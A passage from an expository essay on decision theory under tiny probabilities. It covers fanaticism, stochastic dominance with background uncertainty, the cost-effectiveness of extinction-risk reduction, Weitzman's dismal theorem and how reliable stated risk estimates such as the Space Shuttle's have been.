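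Both lotteries give each person an even chance of each career, and the second adds a bonus, so it is better by the second principle. But in any outcome of the second lottery, compared with any outcome of the first, one person has the same career plus a bonus, and the other has a different career that can't be ranked against the original. If the outcomes can't be ranked either, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, which contradicts the first principle.

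This argument doesn't refute constrained permissivism, which assumes that all outcomes can be ranked and allows only gambles to be incomparable. The argument also starts from individuals' prospects, as does the equal-chances principle that Tarsney rejects. It is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that some outcomes can't be compared.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett also rejects fanaticism, but he doesn't think reason leaves the matter open. He holds that a decision theory states what people should choose if they want to promote value, and that in a clear case of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, they should choose the safe bet. He calls any theory that rejects fanaticism moderate. He finds moderation far more plausible than fanaticism before any objections are considered, and he argues that each objection to moderation either applies only to some moderate theories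 or applies to fanatical ones as well.

Barrett is skeptical of the bounded utility functions that Tarsney permits. Suppose the world almost certainly contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it contains only one. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large, and another adds a single life if it is small. If utility flattens sharply enough as the number of lives grows, the second option has the higher expected utility. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, because it ranks a tiny chance of a tiny gain above the near certainty of a vast one.

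Barrett prefers to ignore probabilities below a vague threshold. The devil's deals then resemble the puzzle about a heap of sand. Cutting a probability by a thousandth never seems to make it negligible, just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but this doesn't show that there is no boundary. The view explains well why every deal looks attractive, but it is still timid, because the person on their deathbed has to refuse one of them.

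The version he is most inclined to accept ignores tiny chances of making a large difference, compared with what would happen anyway. Research on extinction almost certainly changes nothing, so this version ignores its possible benefit, even if extinction and survival are both quite likely. A rule that ignored only the improbable extremes of how the world might turn out could not do this, because neither outcome would be improbable enough to ignore.

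But the rule leads to a cycle of trades. Suppose someone follows it by ignoring chances of 5% or less, and she is certain to receive $1 million. She will pay a little to lower her chance of the million to 95% in return for a sure $50, because she ignores the lost 5%. From that new starting point, she will pay again to lower the chance to 90% and raise the sure sum to $100. Trading back to the certain million would then raise her chance by 10%, which is too much to ignore, so she pays a third time and ends up where she began, minus the three payments.

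Barrett replies that fanatics do worse, because there is no limit to what they would give up to exchange a St Petersburg prize for a fresh ticket. But that exchange requires an infinite gamble, while the trades above and Kosonen's money pump do not.

### How the rest of the world narrows the choice

Constrained permissivism allows some strange preferences. If someone's utility levels off early enough, they may prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney accepts that the view may seem to permit too much, but argues that it permits much less once people allow for background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about value in the world that their choice can't affect.

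His argument uses stochastic dominance, which he considers a requirement of reason. A small example from Barrett shows how the background can matter. Its five states are equally likely, and the numbers are lives.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of the world | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
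| Total with the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the safe bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Neither option dominates the other when they are compared on their own. With the rest of the world included, the safe bet gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lives, while the long shot gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, so the long shot dominates. Anyone who cares only about the total and prefers more to less should choose it, however cautious they are.

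The example depends on a coincidence, because the rest of the world does worst in the one state where the long shot succeeds. Tarsney proves a more general result for cases where the value of the rest of the world is independent of the choice. Saving one life makes the difference to whether the world's total value reaches a given level only if the rest of the world falls short by no more than one life. The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by any amount up to the size of the prize. If the possible values of the rest of the world are spread widely enough, the long shot can be more likely than saving one life to make the difference at every level, as in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt.

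Suppose the background probability falls by the same proportion with each life further from the middle in either direction, and half of it lies within 693 lives of the middle. The table compares saving one life for certain with two different chances of saving 100,000, showing how much each option adds, in millionths, to the chance of reaching a given total.

| Total to reach, relative to the middle | One life for certain | 1-in-500 chance | 1-in-2,000 chance |
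|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lives below | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 lives below | 184 | 368 | 92 |
| At the middle | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 lives above | 184 | 1,632 | 408 |
| 5,000 lives above | 3.4 | 1,993 | 498 |

The 1-in-500 chance is more likely than the safe bet to bring the total above any given level, so it dominates. The 1-in-2,000 chance has an expected value of 50 lives but doesn't dominate, because the safe bet is more likely to keep the total above the lower levels. A larger prize wouldn't change that, since 100,000 lives already covers almost every possible shortfall at those levels. With this background, the long shot starts to dominate at a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

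Tarsney gives an approximate rule for long shots with vast prizes. Let p be the probability of success, s the sure benefit, and R the spread of the background, measured as the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The long shot dominates when

p > s ÷ R

In the example, R is 1,386 lives, so the rule puts the turning point at 1 in 1,386, close to the exact answer. If the prize is much smaller than R, the long shot dominates almost as soon as it has the higher expected value.

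### Spending $3,500 on public health or extinction risk

Tarsney applies the rule to a donor with $3,500, roughly what the best public health charities need to save one life. The sure benefit s is therefore 1.

For the background, he considers all the people and animals that have already lived. Nobody knows how many there were, or whether their lives were good or bad on the whole. If there were 10¹⁸ vertebrates, for example, and each counted for one ten-thousandth as much as a human, their lives would matter as much as 10¹⁴ human lives. With R at 10¹⁴, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴.

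He then uses two published guesses about how far spending can reduce extinction risk. The cautious guess is that the risk this century is 1%, that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it, and that $250 billion would cut the biotechnology risk by 1% of its size. The total risk then falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, so $3,500 buys a reduction of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The optimistic guess is that $100 billion would lower the total risk by a full percentage point. He divides both results by 100 because humanity might survive without going on to a vast future.

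| Guess | Reduction in extinction risk | Chance of securing a vast future | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About a seventh of it |
| Optimistic | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 350 times as high |

If a donor gives the optimistic guess a 1% chance of being right and otherwise accepts the cautious one, the average is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the threshold. Tarsney therefore thinks it very likely that reducing extinction risk dominates, in which case people who reject fanaticism should choose it too. But if the optimistic guess has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, the average falls to about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the donor may choose either option.

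The probabilities in the running example go no lower than 10⁻¹², well above 10⁻¹⁴, so with this background the long shot dominates whenever its expected value is clearly higher.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that value adds up impartially across all beings, including animals that died millions of years ago, which account for almost all of the 10¹⁴. Uncertainty about past humans alone gives a spread in the billions and a threshold of around 10⁻⁹, and even the optimistic guess falls far short of that. Uncertainty about life on other planets could make the spread much larger. What reason requires of the donor therefore depends on how uncertain they are about creatures they can't help. Wilkinson made a similar complaint about the opponents of fanaticism.

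Barrett avoids this result by applying stochastic dominance to the difference a choice makes instead of to the world's total value. In the five-state example, he would compare a one-in-five chance of 1,000 lives with one life for certain and ignore the rest of the world. This position is consistent and suits someone who wants their own donation to achieve something. It is harder to defend for someone who just wants the world to go well, because the safe bet doesn't make any total more likely than the long shot does.

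The background also has to be independent of the long shot. If the rest of the world in the five-state example contains 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3 lives instead, the long shot no longer dominates, because it could leave a total of zero lives and the safe bet never does. Barrett points out that the same unknown facts, such as the laws of physics or human nature, could affect both distant lives and the results of our choices. If extinction research helps mainly in worlds that have gone well anyway, the case for it is weaker.

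The assumption of heavy tails is easier to defend. If the background followed a bell curve, the long shot wouldn't dominate, because far enough below the middle, almost all the probability of falling short of a given level lies just below it, where the safe bet helps more. But anyone who gives some weight to a heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy-tailed background overall. Even with a bell curve, given a spread of 10¹⁴ lives and the optimistic guess, the safe bet would pull ahead only hundreds of standard deviations below the middle. Someone who chose the safe bet for that reason would be relying on a far smaller probability than the long shot's chance of success, which they refused to act on.

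Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence supports a distribution over the future's value with tails so heavy that, as in the Pasadena game, its expected value is undefined. Stochastic dominance can still rank options in such cases, since it only compares their chances of reaching each level of value.

The argument has much less force for people with imprecise probabilities. If the evidence allows any chance from 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the research dominates at some of these probabilities and not at others, and the donor has no weights for averaging them. The research also won't dominate at any probabilities that imply it raises the risk of extinction.

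The argument also doesn't cover the most extreme long shots. Anyone could conceivably be carrying a new pathogen that will wipe out humanity if they pass it on. Expected value could require them to give up restaurants and wear protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance doesn't require these sacrifices if those worth one life lower the risk of extinction by less than 10⁻¹⁴.

The threshold is lower for long shots that require a smaller sacrifice. Bostrom's Pascal gives up one happy day, or about 1/25,000 of a life, so with the same background his threshold is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. That is well below the odds of 10⁻¹⁶ he gave the mugger of keeping his promise. If he values everyone's happy days equally and his odds are independent of the background, handing over the wallet dominates keeping it. At odds of 10⁻²⁰, handing it over wouldn't dominate, however many days the mugger promised.

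## How far the answer depends on invented numbers

The donor with $3,500 had to rely on published guesses about how far money can lower the risk of extinction. Those guesses come from short calculations, and anyone can change the inputs to see which ones determine the result.

### Four lives per dollar

Tarsney estimates how many lives a dollar saves in expectation if it goes towards preventing a catastrophe caused by biotechnology. He multiplies the inputs of his cautious guess by the number of future lives at stake:

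- The 1% risk of extinction this century is the median answer of 89 superforecasters, people with good records on short-term questions, in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. The 80 specialists in the same study gave a median of 6%.
- Biotechnology's share of that risk, a tenth, is Tarsney's own assumption.
- The 1% cut in the biotechnology risk for $250 billion is a stylised figure from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, not a measurement.
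- The figure of 10¹⁷ future lives assumes ten billion lives a century for a billion years.

Each dollar lowers the total risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and multiplying by 10¹⁷ gives 4 lives per dollar. Public health programmes that save a life for $3,500 save about 0.0003 lives per dollar, 14,000 times fewer.

A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold, but some inputs can vary much more than others. Neither the risk of extinction nor biotechnology's share of it can exceed 100%. What money can achieve is far less certain. Todd's optimistic guess from 2017 makes each dollar 2,500 times as effective. The number of future lives can vary the most. Bostrom's figure for a civilisation of digital minds spread across the reachable universe is about 10⁵², which is 10³⁵ times Tarsney's.

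If the other inputs stay fixed, the research beats public health when survival is worth more than about 7 trillion lives, or roughly 700 centuries at ten billion lives a century. The result therefore depends on how long humanity would last, on average, if it survived this century.

### Risk in later centuries

Tarsney's first calculation treats survival this century as enough to secure the next billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity could still die out in the next century, or the one after. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay written against him, gives a similar example, in which a risk of 1 in 100,000 every thousand years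 leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

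Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f of its size and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is f × r × v ÷ r = f × v, so it doesn't depend on the level of risk.

In Tarsney's calculation, $250 billion removes 1% of a tenth of the total risk, so f is 0.001. If v is ten billion lives, the spending saves ten million lives at $25,000 each, seven times the cost of saving a life through public health. The result is the same whether the risk per century is 1%, 6% or 20%, so the forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect it.

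Thorstad's own recalculation uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures. They estimated how many extinction-level biological disasters to expect in a century, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If b is the risk of a biological disaster and r is the total risk, a 1% cut in b this century adds

10¹² × 0.01 × b ÷ r

life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century. With b at 5 in 100,000 and r at 20%, this comes to 2.5 million life-years for $250 billion, or $100,000 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method gives $50. Thorstad's benchmark for public health is about $100. If r is 1%, the cost falls to $5,000. The total risk matters in this version because b stays the same while the other dangers grow, which leaves less of a future to protect.

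He also doubts that the population will stay near ten billion. In a projection by the economists Geruso and Spears, fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The higher figure plus the 8 billion people alive today makes 38 billion lives at stake, and Tarsney's other inputs then imply about $660,000 per life. But the projection holds only if low fertility lasts for centuries. If there is even a 1-in-14,000 chance of the 10¹⁷ lives Tarsney assumed, the research breaks even again.

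Some changes to the model make the research more cost-effective. If each century were worth more than the last, so that the tenth was worth ten times the first, the gain would be f × v ÷ r. The gain is almost identical if centuries have equal value but the spending lowers the risk by the same small fraction in every future century. Either way, saving a life costs $250 if the risk is 1% and $5,000 if it is 20%. The spending is therefore less worthwhile when the risk of extinction is high, even though a high risk sounds like a reason to spend more on preventing it.

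The most helpful change is to assume that the risk will soon fall. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and will be much safer if it survives. If the later risk is q per century, surviving this century is worth v ÷ q. On Tarsney's figures, the research then beats public health if q is below about 1 in 700.

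The danger also has to pass quickly. Thorstad considers a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% a century now and will later drop to 0.1%. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 of a century if it lasts twenty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

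Thorstad thinks the best argument for falling risk may be Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer and value extra consumption less. He has two main doubts about it. The model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

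### A small chance of a vast future

Tarsney replies that even a small chance of a long and safe future is enough, and we can test this reply with numbers. He thinks a probability below about 0.1% for the time of perils would be overconfident.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century, and otherwise stays at 1%. Surviving this century is then worth 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 100, or about 1,100 centuries. Saving a life this way costs about $2,300, slightly less than through public health. The two cost the same if the chance is about 1 in 1,600.

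People can have a real argument about whether the odds of lasting safety are better or worse than 1 in 1,600, and give reasons such as Aschenbrenner's model or the steady arrival of new dangerous technologies. A critic who became convinced that the chance was 1 in 10,000 would reach a different conclusion.

But Tarsney argues that even a one in 10¹⁸ chance of a future with 10⁵² lives is worth 10³⁴ lives, far more than the 10¹⁷ he started with. The research would then save an expected 4 × 10¹⁷ lives per dollar. No study of fertility, technology or politics could produce a figure like 10⁻¹⁸, but the reply doesn't depend on a precise one, because the research would have the higher expected value at any chance above about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

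This reply is sound for people who already follow expected value however small the odds. Thorstad can't persuade them unless he can rule out vast futures almost completely. For everyone else, the reply restates fanaticism, because it works only if odds that small count in full. Tarsney says that it relies on the fanatical side of expected value.

Background uncertainty doesn't justify the research either. The donor with $3,500 would have about a 1.4 × 10⁻³¹ chance of bringing about that future, far below the 10⁻¹⁴ at which the research starts to dominate. The earlier argument depended on a vast future having about a 1% chance if humanity survives this century.

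### A model in which influence fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney starts from the worry that the effects of our choices become harder to predict the further ahead we look. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. Work on preventing pandemics would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by an amount p.

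To estimate p, he imagines that humanity devotes all its labour to survival for a thousand years and raises its chances by only one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours out of a total of about 10¹⁶, so p is 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He intends this as a very cautious lower bound. By his later calculation of four lives per dollar, the same million reduces risk 2,000 times as much, and by Todd's guess, five million times as much.

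The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Such an event could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the arrival of another intelligent species that would have filled the gap if humans had died out. If these events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that the benefit lasts t years is e^(−rt).

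In the simpler version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces w units of value a year. Adding up the years gives approximately

p × w ÷ r

Tarsney sets w at 600,000 units, or six billion healthy years. The pandemic work then beats public health only if r is below 1.2 in 100 million per year.

In the other version, humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years' time and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and the benefit lasts about 1 ÷ r years on average, so the total value of the settled stars grows roughly in proportion to

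p × s³ ÷ r⁴

where s is the speed of settlement. The growth slows for a while once people have settled the whole Milky Way, because stars are scarcer beyond it.

| Nullifying events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
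| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The comparison gives public health work a value of 1 throughout. If humanity settles the stars, pandemic work has the higher expected value when r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, or 1.3% a century. Tarsney finds this plausible but not obvious.

The rate of nullifying events matters most because the value of the work varies with the inverse fourth power of that rate. Cutting it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes the work 10,000 times as valuable. Other inputs matter less than they seem to. Thorstad argues that settlers would take about a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on. That would cut the speed of settlement twentyfold, to a two-hundredth of the speed of light, but the break-even rate would fall only about ninefold, to 0.145% a century.

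The results for an Earthbound humanity depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and future people produce a hundred times as much value on Earth and nearby planets as people do today, the pandemic work has the higher expected value whenever r is below 0.6% a year. That break-even rate is 500,000 times as high as before, even though nobody has left the solar system.

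### How much of the result rests on tiny probabilities

Tarsney looks for the lowest odds that he thinks a reasonable person could give to favourable assumptions, rather than choosing a single value for r, and calculates what follows from those odds alone. He gives settlement of the stars at least a 1-in-1,000 chance and, if it happens, gives at least the same chance to r being one in a million or less. Together these assumptions have a probability of one in a million, and they make the pandemic work at least 47 times as valuable as public health.

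He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that future people build computers around stars and use them to run 10²⁵ happy digital minds per star. This raises the value to 160 billion times that of public health. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the odds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident. Even if the reviewer is right, the figure of 47 still holds, because it doesn't depend on digital minds.

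The figure of 47 still depends on very small odds. The money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference to survival, and the favourable future then has a one-in-a-million chance of following, so the combined chance is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Including the digital minds lowers it to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

To measure this dependence, Tarsney asks how much probability he would have to cut from each option's tails to change the ranking. On cautious assumptions, a cut of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to make public health the better choice. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million, and each of the favourable assumptions about the future is more likely than not, the cut might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more. Two people who both follow expected value could therefore fund the pandemic work for different reasons, one because the odds seem decent and the other because the possible benefit is enormous. Someone who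 rejects fanaticism has to know which reason applies before objecting, and that depends on the same guesses.

### Infinite losses from climate change

These calculations give a finite answer once someone has chosen the inputs. But in the economics of climate change, uncertainty about one input can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman (2009) proved this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called the result the dismal theorem.

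In a simplified version, let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let utility be 1 − 1/C. Like Jones's function with γ at 2, this has an upper limit but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve centred on today's level with standard deviation s. The average of 1/C is then e^(s²/2), which is finite for every s.

But nobody knows what s is in a climate that humans have never experienced. Suppose it is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on. The average of 1/C becomes

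(½ × 1.6) + (¼ × 7.4) + (⅛ × 90) + (1/16 × 2,981) + (1/32 × 268,337) + …

The terms are about 0.8, 1.8, 11, 186 and 8,386, and they keep growing. Each spread gives a finite expected loss, but the average over all of them is infinite. In Weitzman's version, people learn about the spread from a limited number of observations. More observations make large spreads less likely, but their probability never falls fast enough to make the average finite. Weitzman (2011) describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages.

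If the expected loss is infinite, society should give up almost everything to reduce it. To get a usable answer, someone has to say how bad the worst outcome can be. Weitzman did this with a figure for the value society places on its own survival, and the expected loss grows without limit as that figure rises.

The table shows how much the choice matters. It uses the same utility function and an invented heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that consumption falls by a factor of at least 10ᵈ is 1 in 100d³. The chance of at least a tenfold fall is therefore 1 in 100, and the chance of at least a hundredfold fall is 1 in 800.

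| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Chance of reaching it | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 1 in 800 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,700 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 6,400 | 66% |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 21,600 | 98% |

Nobody could live for long on a thousandth of today's average consumption, so the last three rows all describe human extinction. They differ only in how bad extinction is assumed to be. Climate science can't settle how bad it would be, yet that assumption determines whether society should give up a third of its consumption or nearly all of it.

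In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees with Weitzman that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to many kinds of uncertainty. In the simplified version, the infinity disappears if the spread has a ceiling or if zero consumption has finite utility. Nordhaus's later work, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, adds that the right response also depends on whether society can learn about a danger in time to prevent it, as it might with a disaster that gives decades of warning.

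Robert Pindyck, who wrote in the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman and Nordhaus, objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption nears zero. If its value has a limit, a heavy tail no longer makes the expected loss infinite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Suppose one forecast has a heavy tail, and another gives a 2% chance of a tenfold fall in consumption and no chance of anything worse. Removing the risk in the second forecast is worth 15% of consumption. Removing the heavy-tailed risk is worth only 8% if consumption can't fall below 10% of today's level, but 35% if the lowest possible level is 0.1%.

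Weitzman told his critics that he was more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details. That is the stronger position, because his practical claim, that this kind of uncertainty can matter more than how heavily economists discount the future, requires only a large finite loss. The theorem's infinite loss depends on an assumption about utility that few people would defend at the extreme.

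### Break-even figures and combined changes

A break-even figure is often more useful than a best guess. Someone who can't estimate the risk of extinction in later centuries might still have a view on whether it will be above or below 1 in 700. This helps only when the break-even figure is in a range that evidence can address. If the figure is 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰, nobody can tell odds slightly above it from odds slightly below it.

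Changing one input at a time can also mislead. The table below gives the cost of saving a life by reducing extinction risk, using three published figures for how much a dollar reduces that risk and three levels of risk in later centuries. It assumes ten billion lives per century. The first row treats Tarsney's lower bound, which covers a thousand years, as if it applied to this century alone.

| Reduction in extinction risk per dollar | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk one in a million |
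|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's lower bound (2 × 10⁻²⁰) | $50 million | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Four-lives calculation (4 × 10⁻¹⁷) | $25,000 | $2,500 | $2.50 |
| Todd's guess (10⁻¹³) | $10 | $1 | a tenth of a cent |

In the middle row, whether extinction research beats public health at $3,500 a life depends on the later risk. Public health wins at every later risk in the top row, and research wins at every one in the bottom row. A donor who varied only the later risk would conclude that it was crucial, and might overlook the larger dispute about what the money can do.

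In the running example, if both ranges vary together on a logarithmic scale, the long shot has the higher expected value in 72% of the combinations. The long shot's average of 29 million lives makes the case look far more one-sided. But the 72% doesn't measure evidence either, because it depends on where someone set the ends of the ranges.

Researching an input further is worth paying for only if the result could change the choice. Suppose a donor accepts the middle row and thinks later risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. The average is about 0.00022 lives per dollar, which is less than public health offers, so the donor funds public health. If a study could reveal the true risk, the donor would switch half the time and save 20% more lives on average, so the study would be worth up to a sixth of the budget.

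No study can measure the risk of extinction in the thirtieth century. It is easier to investigate what a particular project can achieve. Researchers can test whether a new method detects pathogens sooner, or work out what share of large asteroids a survey has found, though estimating the resulting change in extinction risk still takes judgement. Demographers will learn over the coming decades whether fertility keeps falling. A better estimate of this century's total risk would be less useful than it sounds, because that figure cancels out of the calculation if the risk stays constant and biotechnology's share of it is known.

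Some conclusions hold under quite different views of the future. Many governments are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. If $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk from biotechnology, and biotechnology accounts for a tenth of a 1% risk, a life-year costs about $250 even if the risk of extinction never falls. It costs about $9,000 if the population shrinks as Geruso and Spears project. By their own standards, these governments should then pay for the work, even if people never travel to the stars or create digital minds. The conclusion depends on what the money achieves, and it fails at Tarsney's lower bound, where a life-year costs about $500,000 at a constant 1% risk.

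In the climate example, giving up 8% of consumption to remove the risk is worthwhile at every floor in the table, but giving up half is not. The claim that a donor should choose extinction research over public health is much less secure, because it can fail if the later risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a century, or if a dollar achieves a tenth as much as expected. Published guesses about what a dollar achieves differ by a factor of five million.

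## How reliable stated odds and benefits have been

Guesses that differ by a factor of five million can't all be close to the truth. Some might deserve trust if the people or methods behind them had done well on similar questions. Records from engineering, forecasting and health economics let us compare predictions with outcomes, though the comparison is much more informative for common events than for rare ones.

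### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and adding the two cases gives

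P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the argument looks solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if it were flawed, at 1 in 1,000 again. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The chance of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a new calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the overall chance.

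A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill.

A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the planets and stars around us, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five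 years. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion, so in this case the flaw gave no reason to think the collider more dangerous.

That is why P(X | not A) matters so much. The table holds the flaw rate fixed at 1 in 1,000 and the report's figure at 1 in a billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
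| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this probability is for a particle collider. They answer the worry that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil by saying that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal gives the mugger much the same reply. The formula matters in practice only where there is some plausible mechanism for disaster.

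Very confident figures seem hard to justify when the argument behind them could be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the argument for that figure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁷. The safety analysis that Mangano published with Steven Giddings is more careful. It gives no probability and uses three arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones fail. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and they were independent, all three would fail only once in a billion times, but arguments in the same field are rarely fully independent.

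A supporter of long shots could use the same formula to raise the odds of success. Suppose a model gives a project a one-in-a-trillion chance, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the project's chance is one in a million. The overall chance is then about one in 100 million, ten thousand times the model's figure. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and if the model is wrong, the project might also do harm. The formula gives a good reason to distrust the tiny probability, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement.

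### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among NASA's working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among its managers. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these figures in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

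*NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk* reported that NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2004. It lost no more before the programme ended in 2011, after 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39% on the engineers' estimate.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a study by NASA analysts, used lessons from 30 years of flights to reconstruct the early risks. It put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last flight, according to the space news site collectSPACE.

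The flights can't show whether this reconstruction is better than the engineers' estimate. The chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 flights is 20% if the risk was 1 in 100, and 19% if it was as high as the reconstruction suggests. The same flights are strong evidence against the managers' figure, which implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of even one loss.

A manager could have made a much better estimate by allowing for the chance of being wrong. A manager who was 90% confident in the figure of 1 in 100,000, and gave the other 10% to the engineers' figure, should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

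### What it takes to test a small probability

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3 ÷ p. So to be reasonably confident that a risk is no higher than a claimed value p, we need about 3 ÷ p trials without a failure.

| Claimed risk | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
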